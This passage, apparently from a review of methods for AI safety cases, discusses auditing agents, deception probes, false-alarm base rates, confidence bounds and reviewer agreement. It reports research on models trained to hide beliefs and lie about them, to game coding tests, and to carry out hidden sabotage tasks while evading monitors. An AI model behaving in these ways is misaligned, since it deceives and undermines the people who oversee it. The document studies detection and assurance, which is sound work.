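| Conversation, plus answers whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus changes to activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

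The three best tools are all black-box tools, in which a second AI model writes varied prompts. Changing activations to encourage honesty made the results worse, partly because the models then reported faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

Sparse autoencoders helped with a few models. One group of models had learned to criticise proposals to regulate AI. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs using conversation alone, in 8 with an autoencoder, and in 15 with one of the black-box tools. For another model, the autoencoder revealed features for the format of programming problems, but the agent still failed to work out that the model was cheating by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems.

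AuditBench measures detection but not false alarms, because every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour and wrong guesses carry no penalty. A developer using an auditing agent in a safety case would also need to know how often it flags a harmless model.

Success also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. The easiest had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, while the hardest had learned from examples and had stronger training against confessing. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that black-box audits succeeded more often on models that talked more readily about their planted bias, with a rank correlation of 0.79. *Pando* (2026) varied whether models explained their own behaviour truthfully. When they did, black-box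 prompting matched or beat every interpretability method. A comparison based only on models that readily disclose their behaviour could therefore give a misleading idea of which tools to use on a model that conceals its aims.

### Probes for deception

A probe can give an answer for every statement a model makes, so researchers can measure both its detection rate and its false-alarm rate. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a mistake in how the published code set the alarm threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

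Cooney and colleagues also questioned whether the models in earlier tests were lying. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes is false. A model that has learned to say the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may repeat it without any belief about the sky.

To get clearer cases, they trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and to reveal them in their written reasoning but not in their answers. One model believed that the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but when the user asked whether it thought they were male or female, it denied having any information about this.

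The researchers then compared four detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it does not flag, so guessing scores 0.5. When models lied because of a prompt, the three detectors that did not read the models' reasoning had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. Their scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 for models that had been trained to lie. The fourth detector, a language model that read the reasoning, scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

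Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues later got better results with larger probes, trained on about 163,000 conversations (*Telling FIBS*, October 2026). In one test, two models gave the same denial of having a particular hidden goal. The denial was true for one model and a lie for the other, so nobody could tell from the words alone which model was lying. Their best probe caught 94% of the lies with a false-alarm rate of 3%. Hollinsworth and colleagues say their probes work well in the setting where Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective.

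The researchers also tested the probes on AI agents that carried out a hidden task while doing their normal work. On one set of tasks, the probes scored a randomly chosen harmful step higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 98.7% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. However, the researchers had told the agents to carry out the hidden tasks, and a model that sabotages its work without being told to might differ internally.

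### When deception is rare

Even a very accurate detector may produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that it catches 95% of deceptive conversations, raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones, and one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million conversations:

- 100 are deceptive, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 are honest, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.
- Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, which is about 0.94%, or 1 in 106.

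If the detector does not flag a conversation, the chance that it is deceptive falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 198,000. This is useful evidence about that conversation, but in every million conversations the detector still misses five deceptive ones.

Whether the detector is adequate depends on what people do when it raises an alarm. If reviewers can check about 10,000 conversations, they could find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones. But the first Anthropic sketch requires the company to withdraw a model after more than a handful of alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a completely honest model would cause, on average, five alarms in its first 500 conversations. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%.

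A second detector can help if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would flag about 90 of the 95 deceptive conversations that the first flagged and only about 100 of the 9,999 honest ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be correct. If both detectors mistakenly flag stories about dishonest characters, the second will remove far fewer false alarms. This is why Nanda wants methods that fail in different ways.

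### When no test fails

A developer may instead report that a safeguard worked in every test. Let p be the chance that it fails in any one test. If the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on p at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

After 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, all 300 tests would pass less than 5% of the time. To lower the bound to 0.01%, the developer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

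A few tests put only a very weak bound on how often a method fails. In Anthropic's first sketch, the features work on all three model organisms. Even if these were a random sample of all the ways a model could be misaligned, the method could still fail on up to 63% of those ways.

Repeating tests on similar models does not solve this problem. AuditBench includes 896 runs for each set of tools, so if a tool succeeded every time, the formula would give a bound of about 0.33%. But those runs cover only 14 hidden behaviours. If runs on the same behaviour tend to succeed or fail together, it may be more accurate to count them as 14 tests, which gives a bound of about 19%.

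### Which cases to test

Both calculations assume that the test cases resemble the cases that matter. Cooney and colleagues show that a probe that does well on lies a model was prompted to tell may do no better than guessing on lies it was trained to tell. If the probe flags deceptive and honest conversations equally often, an alarm leaves the chance of deception unchanged at 1 in 10,000.

Once reviewers agree on the test cases, they can reject a tool without agreeing on how it works. Suppose they require a detection rate of at least 95% with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe meets this standard on the published figure but not on the corrected one, whether or not its direction represents deception. Anthropic also avoids this question in its first sketch by claiming only that the features detect dangerous reasoning, not that they correctly describe the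 model's computations.

Choosing the test cases still takes judgement. Hollinsworth and colleagues sometimes count a model as believing something if it could not have done well in training without learning it. Cooney and colleagues instead looked for the belief in the model's written reasoning and checked that it also affected other tasks. A reviewer who accepts only one of these standards may exclude the cases that another reviewer considers most important.

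Cooney and colleagues also point out that to include a lie in a test, researchers must first establish that the model believes the opposite, which is itself a form of lie detection. The tests can therefore include only lies that researchers can already detect in some setting, and the most dangerous lies may be ones they cannot detect in any setting.

Partly for this reason, Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they will help auditors find problems alongside other tools, which requires only moderate accuracy. The strong hope is that they will support claims such as "there is at least a 95% probability that this model does not believe it has this goal". They considered the weak hope plausible but thought the methods available in June 2026 were far from achieving the strong one. Hollinsworth and colleagues' results strengthen the case for the weak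 hope, but a developer who wanted to rely on the strong one would still have to explain why a model with a planted goal is a good substitute for one that acquired its goal by accident.

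## Confidence figures, checklists and agreement between reviewers

A good enough lie detector might let a developer assign a 95% probability to one premise of a safety case. Most cases have many premises, so someone has to combine the figures. Safety engineers have developed formulas for this, while interpretability researchers have mostly proposed checklists. With either approach, people still have to choose the figures or decide whether an explanation meets each item.

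### Ten premises at 95%

Suppose a safety case has ten premises, its conclusion follows if they are all true, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the premises are independent, the probability that all ten are true is about 60%:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If the reviewer knows nothing about how the premises depend on one another, they can add up the doubts instead. Each premise has a 5% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 10 × 5%, or 50%. The probability that all ten are true is therefore at least 50%, and it is exactly 50% if no two premises are ever false together. It is highest, at 95%, if a single hidden mistake would make all ten false at once and nothing else could make any of them false.

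The same ten figures can therefore support an answer anywhere from 50% to 95%. To narrow the range, the reviewer has to judge how the premises depend on one another, for example whether they all rely on the same team of testers.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend either calculation for general use, although they had proposed both. The calculated confidence falls at every level of the argument, so the figure for the main claim always comes out very low. Both calculations also ignore the reason an argument has several premises. Suppose two teams look for a serious fault in a program, one by testing and the other by analysing the code, and each would miss such a fault 10% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 1% of the time, so two clean reports should make a reviewer more confident than one.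 But multiplying 90% by 90% gives 81%, which is lower than either team's figure.

Their new method has different formulas for different kinds of argument, including one for premises that back each other up. Reviewers use it only after they have checked the logic and dealt with the defeaters. For a claim that rests directly on evidence, the formula is:

confidence in the claim = P(claim | measurement) × confidence in the side-condition

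In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, the measurement is how much of a program the tests exercised, and the claim is that the program contains no unreachable code. The side-condition might be that the testers measured the code that runs, not the version that programmers write. If the first figure is 98% and the second is 95%, confidence in the claim is about 93%. Someone who knows the subject has to estimate both figures, and they acknowledge that these estimates are subjective judgements, preferably reached by consensus.

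Confidence figures can show reviewers which premise needs more work, even when the figures are rough guesses. If a conclusion depends on ten independent premises, nine at 99% confidence and one at 70%, the probability that all ten are true is about 64%. Raising the weak premise to 90% would bring that to 82%, while making the other nine certain would bring it only to 70%.

### Formulas that give implausible answers

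In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway tested twelve earlier methods. They first tried to reproduce each inventor's own example, then looked for a similar one that gave an implausible result. Where they could, they kept the original structure and weights to avoid the objection that they had misapplied the method. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve.

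One of the nine, by Denney, Pai and Habli, combines ratings with weighted averages. If a system has ten equally important hazards, and the developer has certainly controlled nine but done nothing about the tenth, the average confidence is 90%, although the system is plainly unsafe. Averaging makes sense when a strength in one place can make up for a weakness in another, which is not true of these hazards.

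Only two of the twelve methods had been assessed empirically. The inventors of the others had usually shown one example with a plausible result, which is weak evidence of how a method will do elsewhere. The methods also need settings such as weights and rules for combining figures. Graydon and Holloway found no strict guidelines for choosing these and thought it might be impossible to write any. They concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system is safe enough.

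Bloomfield and Rushby say that the counterexamples do not affect their new method. That is a good reason to prefer it to the older ones. But Graydon and Holloway also wanted controlled experiments or historical studies, because a formula can avoid every known counterexample and still give poor results when safety engineers use it.

Verbal estimates can mislead as badly as numerical ones. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, where people understood a "fair chance" of success in different ways. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers were seriously worried about how the space shuttle's seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that made the risk look much smaller.

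### Confidence in an AI safety case

Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to frontier AI in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They used a template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template includes the claim of "no risk" from novel attacks that Feakins and colleagues criticised. For a small fragment of it with seven components, they calculated that a reviewer would need 99.3% confidence in each component to have 95% confidence in the whole. They got the same figure whether they multiplied the confidence levels or added up the doubts.

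Barrett and colleagues expect such high confidence to be very hard to achieve, especially for judgements about the future. A full safety case would be harder still, because with 100 independent components, each would need about 99.95% confidence. However, this calculation assumes that every component has to be true, so a developer with several separate arguments for the same claim might not need such high figures. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a practical method can be found.

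A developer can also gain confidence by making a weaker claim, such as that a model has at most a 1% chance of causing damage above a stated amount, rather than that it poses no risk. A reader then has to keep track of two probabilities, the one stated in the claim and the probability that the claim is true. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast. If a forecaster who predicts sunshine is right 19 times out of 20, we can be 95% confident in the prediction. Forecasters find out every day whether they were right, but nobody has a comparable record for frontier AI safety cases, so there is much less to base a confidence figure on.

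To make the figures reproducible, Barrett and colleagues propose a version of the Delphi method in which language models replace the experts. In the usual method, experts make estimates separately, see a summary of one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own estimates. Anyone can rerun the language-model version and read the reasons, which may make it more transparent than asking people.

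This procedure would reduce one kind of disagreement, but someone has to choose the models and write their instructions. Models trained on similar text may also make the same mistakes and so give the same wrong figure. Like the rule "always prefer the later theory", the procedure could be easy to apply consistently and still give a bad answer.

Confidence figures are more useful for deciding what to do next than for certifying a model as safe. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters by how likely each is to be correct, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve. A developer who ranks two defeaters in the wrong order loses some time, whereas one who wrongly certifies a model as safe may release a dangerous one. Barrett and colleagues also found that trying to estimate confidence can improve a safety case even when the final number is hard to defend.

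### How much rests on the starting probability

The evidence that a safety case needs also depends on how dangerous the reviewer thought the model was beforehand. By Bayes's theorem:

odds of danger after the evidence = odds of danger before ÷ likelihood ratio

Here the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the model is safe than if it is dangerous. Suppose that a company will accept at most a 0.25% chance that a model is secretly working against it. The ratio that the evidence has to reach is:

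| Probability of danger before the evidence | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 4 |
| 3% | About 12 |
| 20% | About 100 |

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of just over 12 would satisfy a reviewer who initially put the chance of danger at 3%. A reviewer who started at 20% would still put it at 2%, eight times the limit. The two could agree on the formula, the limit and the strength of the evidence, and still disagree about whether to accept the case.

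Salmon's coin tosses showed that enough evidence can overcome such differences, but strong evidence is hard to get for a model that may recognise when it is being tested. If a safe model always passes a test, a likelihood ratio of 100 requires that a dangerous model pass it only 1% of the time. To establish that, the developer would need to know how dangerous models behave when they are trying to pass.

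### Precise figures and vague words

A measurement can also depend on a choice that the final figure does not show. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. If a company had promised extra safeguards for models above 40 hours, whether this model needed them would depend on the scoring rule.

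Whether to count a task that a model completed by cheating depends on the purpose of the measurement. There is little reason to count it when measuring how much honest work the model can do, but someone worried about what the model might achieve by any means may want to include it. The figure "11.3" is given to one decimal place, but readers can't tell from it which rule METR used.

Anthropic has expressed some of its verdicts in words rather than numbers. Its system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, described the risk from misalignment as "very low" and later in 2026 as "low". Readers can tell that the assessment became less favourable, but not by how much, or whether another assessor would have chosen the same word.

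One of Anthropic's thresholds, a sustained twofold acceleration of research, includes a number but still requires judgment. If AI clearly made research ten times faster for a year, few people would deny that the company had crossed the threshold. In a closer case, someone has to decide how to measure research progress, how fast it would have been without AI, and how long an acceleration has to last to count as sustained.

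### Reporting every defensible setting

Researchers can deal with some of these choices by reporting the results under all of them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) proposes this for claims about circuits that a developer files with a regulator. The procedure has four main steps:

1. List every setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each.
2. Publish computer code that turns each result into a claim, so that neither a person nor a language model has to interpret it.
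3. Run the analysis with every combination of settings, and find the share that gives the most common claim.
4. Accept the claim for filing only if that share is at least 1 − α, where α is the amount of disagreement that the regulator will tolerate.

Three kinds of ablation, four metrics and five random starting points give 60 combinations. If 48 of them produce the same claim, agreement is 80%. A regulator that tolerates at most 5% disagreement would reject the claim without having to decide which setting is right.

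This makes the rule give a definite answer once people agree on the list and on α. But the developer writes the list, and the share depends on what is in it. If two kinds of ablation support opposite claims, each claim has a share of 50%. If the developer adds 18 small variations of the first kind and they all support the same claim as it does, that claim's share rises to 95%. The regulator still has to judge whether the list is fair, though it may not need to choose between the settings.

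The procedure is also new. *Explanation Multiplicity* found that circuit claims changed under other defensible settings, but it tested only one model and one task. A second test, with 924 combinations of settings on a Pythia model, was planned but had not been run.

### Checklists for explanations

Other proposals list properties that a good explanation should have. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee and colleagues want claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In their example, a model translates an English sentence about a doctor into Spanish and makes the doctor a man, and researchers find a neuron that causes the masculine translation. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor", which would suggest a bias, or "male", which would not.

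Reproducibility alone does not exclude either explanation, because both are consistent with the neuron behaving the same way whenever researchers repeat the test on similar sentences. The explanations make different predictions about a sentence that clearly describes a female doctor, so testing that sentence can help distinguish them.

*Position* (2026) suggests a checklist for reviewers of papers on explainable AI. It covers whether the claims are falsifiable, whether the tests of faithfulness match what the explanation is supposed to do, and whether the researchers have tested the method with people in the setting where it will be used. Its example of a clear aim is counterfactual explanation, which identifies the smallest feasible change to an input that would change the model's decision. A bank might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with £2,000 more in savings. Anyone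 with access to the model can add £2,000 to her savings and see whether the decision changes. It is harder to check that this was the smallest feasible change, because someone has to decide how to compare £2,000 in savings with, say, another year in the same job.

Lan and colleagues call for shared auditing guidelines in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, but think it is too early to fix the list. They want researchers to develop the guidelines on a public platform where anyone can post failed replications, criticisms and results too small for a paper. The guidelines should set only minimum requirements and change as the evidence does. They also warn that a checklist can create "a false sense of rigor", and say that nobody should rely on the system until people have tested it in practice.

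### When an exact checklist still leaves room

The most detailed criteria come from Mechanistic Validity, a website with no named author. It groups them into five kinds of validity and rates a claim by whichever kind has the least support. It gives the claim a tier instead of a score, because a figure such as 0.73 would imply more precision than the evidence supports.

Many of the individual criteria do have numbers. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Construct Validity* (2026), researchers should name a metric, a threshold and a dataset before they collect evidence. For example, they could agree to reject a circuit if its faithfulness is below 0.50 on reworded prompts. According to the site, no published circuit study is known to have done this.

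Another criterion is that two methods with different assumptions should find mostly the same components. The measure is:

J = components that both methods found ÷ components that either method found

The circuit passes if J, the number of components both methods find divided by the number found by at least one, is 0.5 or higher. If each method finds ten components and they share seven, J is 7/13, or about 0.54, and the circuit passes. If they share six, J is 6/14, or about 0.43, and it fails.

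Some of the numbers leave gaps. For example, a head that copies names should have a copying score above 0.5, and one below 0.3 fails, but the result for a score of 0.4 is unclear. The minimality rule is stricter than Wang and colleagues' version, because removing any single component has to lower faithfulness by more than a set amount, with 2% as the suggested default. Removing a backup head on its own may make no difference, so a circuit that correctly includes one could fail. Mechanistic Validity sensibly asks researchers to report such backups, but a reviewer still has to decide whether the circuit passes.

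The site also applies its criteria to a small network that does modular addition, or clock arithmetic. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* gives the explanation of this network the highest verdict, "validated", within the limits of a toy model. But some of the passes are hard to square with the written rules:

- Falsifiability: the explanation gets a "strong pass" because it makes exact predictions about the network's parameters. The case study does not identify a threshold that the researchers set in advance.
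- Task specificity: the rule calls for a comparison with a related task. The network has only one task, and the case study counts this as a pass.
- Alternatives: Mechanistic Validity's *Interpretive Validity* (2026) requires researchers to test at least one other circuit and one other interpretation. The case study instead argues that the explanation is too complete for an alternative to be plausible.

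The case study may follow an earlier version of the rules, and its verdict may well be reasonable, since a very complete explanation could be better evidence than a weak one that passed every required test. But then the verdict comes from the assessor's judgement about the evidence, and another assessor who followed the written rules could refuse the top tier. They could also question the statement that every parameter is explained, because *Modular addition without black-boxes* objects to an earlier description of such a network.

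### How often reviewers agree

If a standard leaves little to judgement, people who apply it separately should reach similar verdicts. Researchers have seldom measured such agreement for safety arguments. Greenwell and colleagues' two reviewers marked mostly different passages, but two people are too few to show how much reviewers generally agree.

Joshi and colleagues had eight annotators, including several language models, compare what interpretability papers claimed with what their methods could support. The annotators placed each claim and its method on the same scale, and a claim that ranked higher than its method counted as an overclaim.

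To measure agreement, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Alpha ranged from 0.52 to 0.64 across the different types of paper. For papers on finding circuits, it was 0.55, so the annotators disagreed a little less than half as much as they would have by chance. A common guideline is to draw even tentative conclusions only if alpha is at least 0.667, and no type of paper reached that.

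Annotators also differed in strictness. GPT-5.2 labelled 50.5% of 186 claims as overclaims, and DeepSeek-V3 labelled 34.4%, though both gave similar confidence ratings. The verdict on a paper reviewed by only one of them could therefore depend on which one reviewed it. These figures cover judgements about wording and evidence, so they do not show how well reviewers would agree on whether a circuit is correct or a model is safe.

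Medicine has a shared scale for a similar kind of judgement, GRADE, which Lan and colleagues cite as a precedent. It rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, with published guidance on when to raise or lower a rating. Raters can still disagree, but because they use the same four grades, researchers can measure how often they disagree and identify which part of the guidance causes it. Barrett and colleagues knew of no standard guidelines for assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases. Until developers share a scale, nobody can tell whether two companies mean the same thing by "low" risk.

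### What independent review adds

The person who wrote a safety case is badly placed to apply a rule that leaves room for judgement. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that some of the people looking for defeaters come from outside the company and have the explicit goal of finding flaws.

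Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples are a good example of what outsiders can contribute, since the two had no stake in the formulas they tested.

As with detectors, a second reviewer helps most if their mistakes differ from the first one's. Suppose each reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing a serious defect. If their chances are independent, at least one of three reviewers will notice it 87.5% of the time. If they all have the same training and look in the same places, the figure may stay close to 50%. Kuhn trusted scientists' shared training to guide them where the rules ran out, but reviewers with the same training may also miss the same defects. Greenwell and colleagues' two reviewers marked different passages, which is useful for finding defects but would be worrying if each had given a final verdict alone.

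Independent reviewers can also show whether an analyst's choice matters. If they choose their own settings without seeing one another's work and still reach the same verdict, the choice probably makes little difference in that case. If their verdicts differ, they can trace the disagreement to a particular setting or premise.

Some mistakes are found only after the review. Cooney and colleagues found the error in the deception probe's alarm threshold after the probe's results had appeared, and anyone who had relied on the original detection rate would have needed to know. Lan and colleagues propose recording the experiments and assumptions behind each claim, so that reviewers can find every claim a correction affects.

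The board making the final decision needs to see where reviewers disagree. If two reviewers are 90% confident in a safety case and a third is 40% confident because she doubts that the testers were skilled enough, the average is about 73%. If the board sees only the average, it misses her doubt about the testers, the one thing it could act on by having more skilled testers repeat the work.
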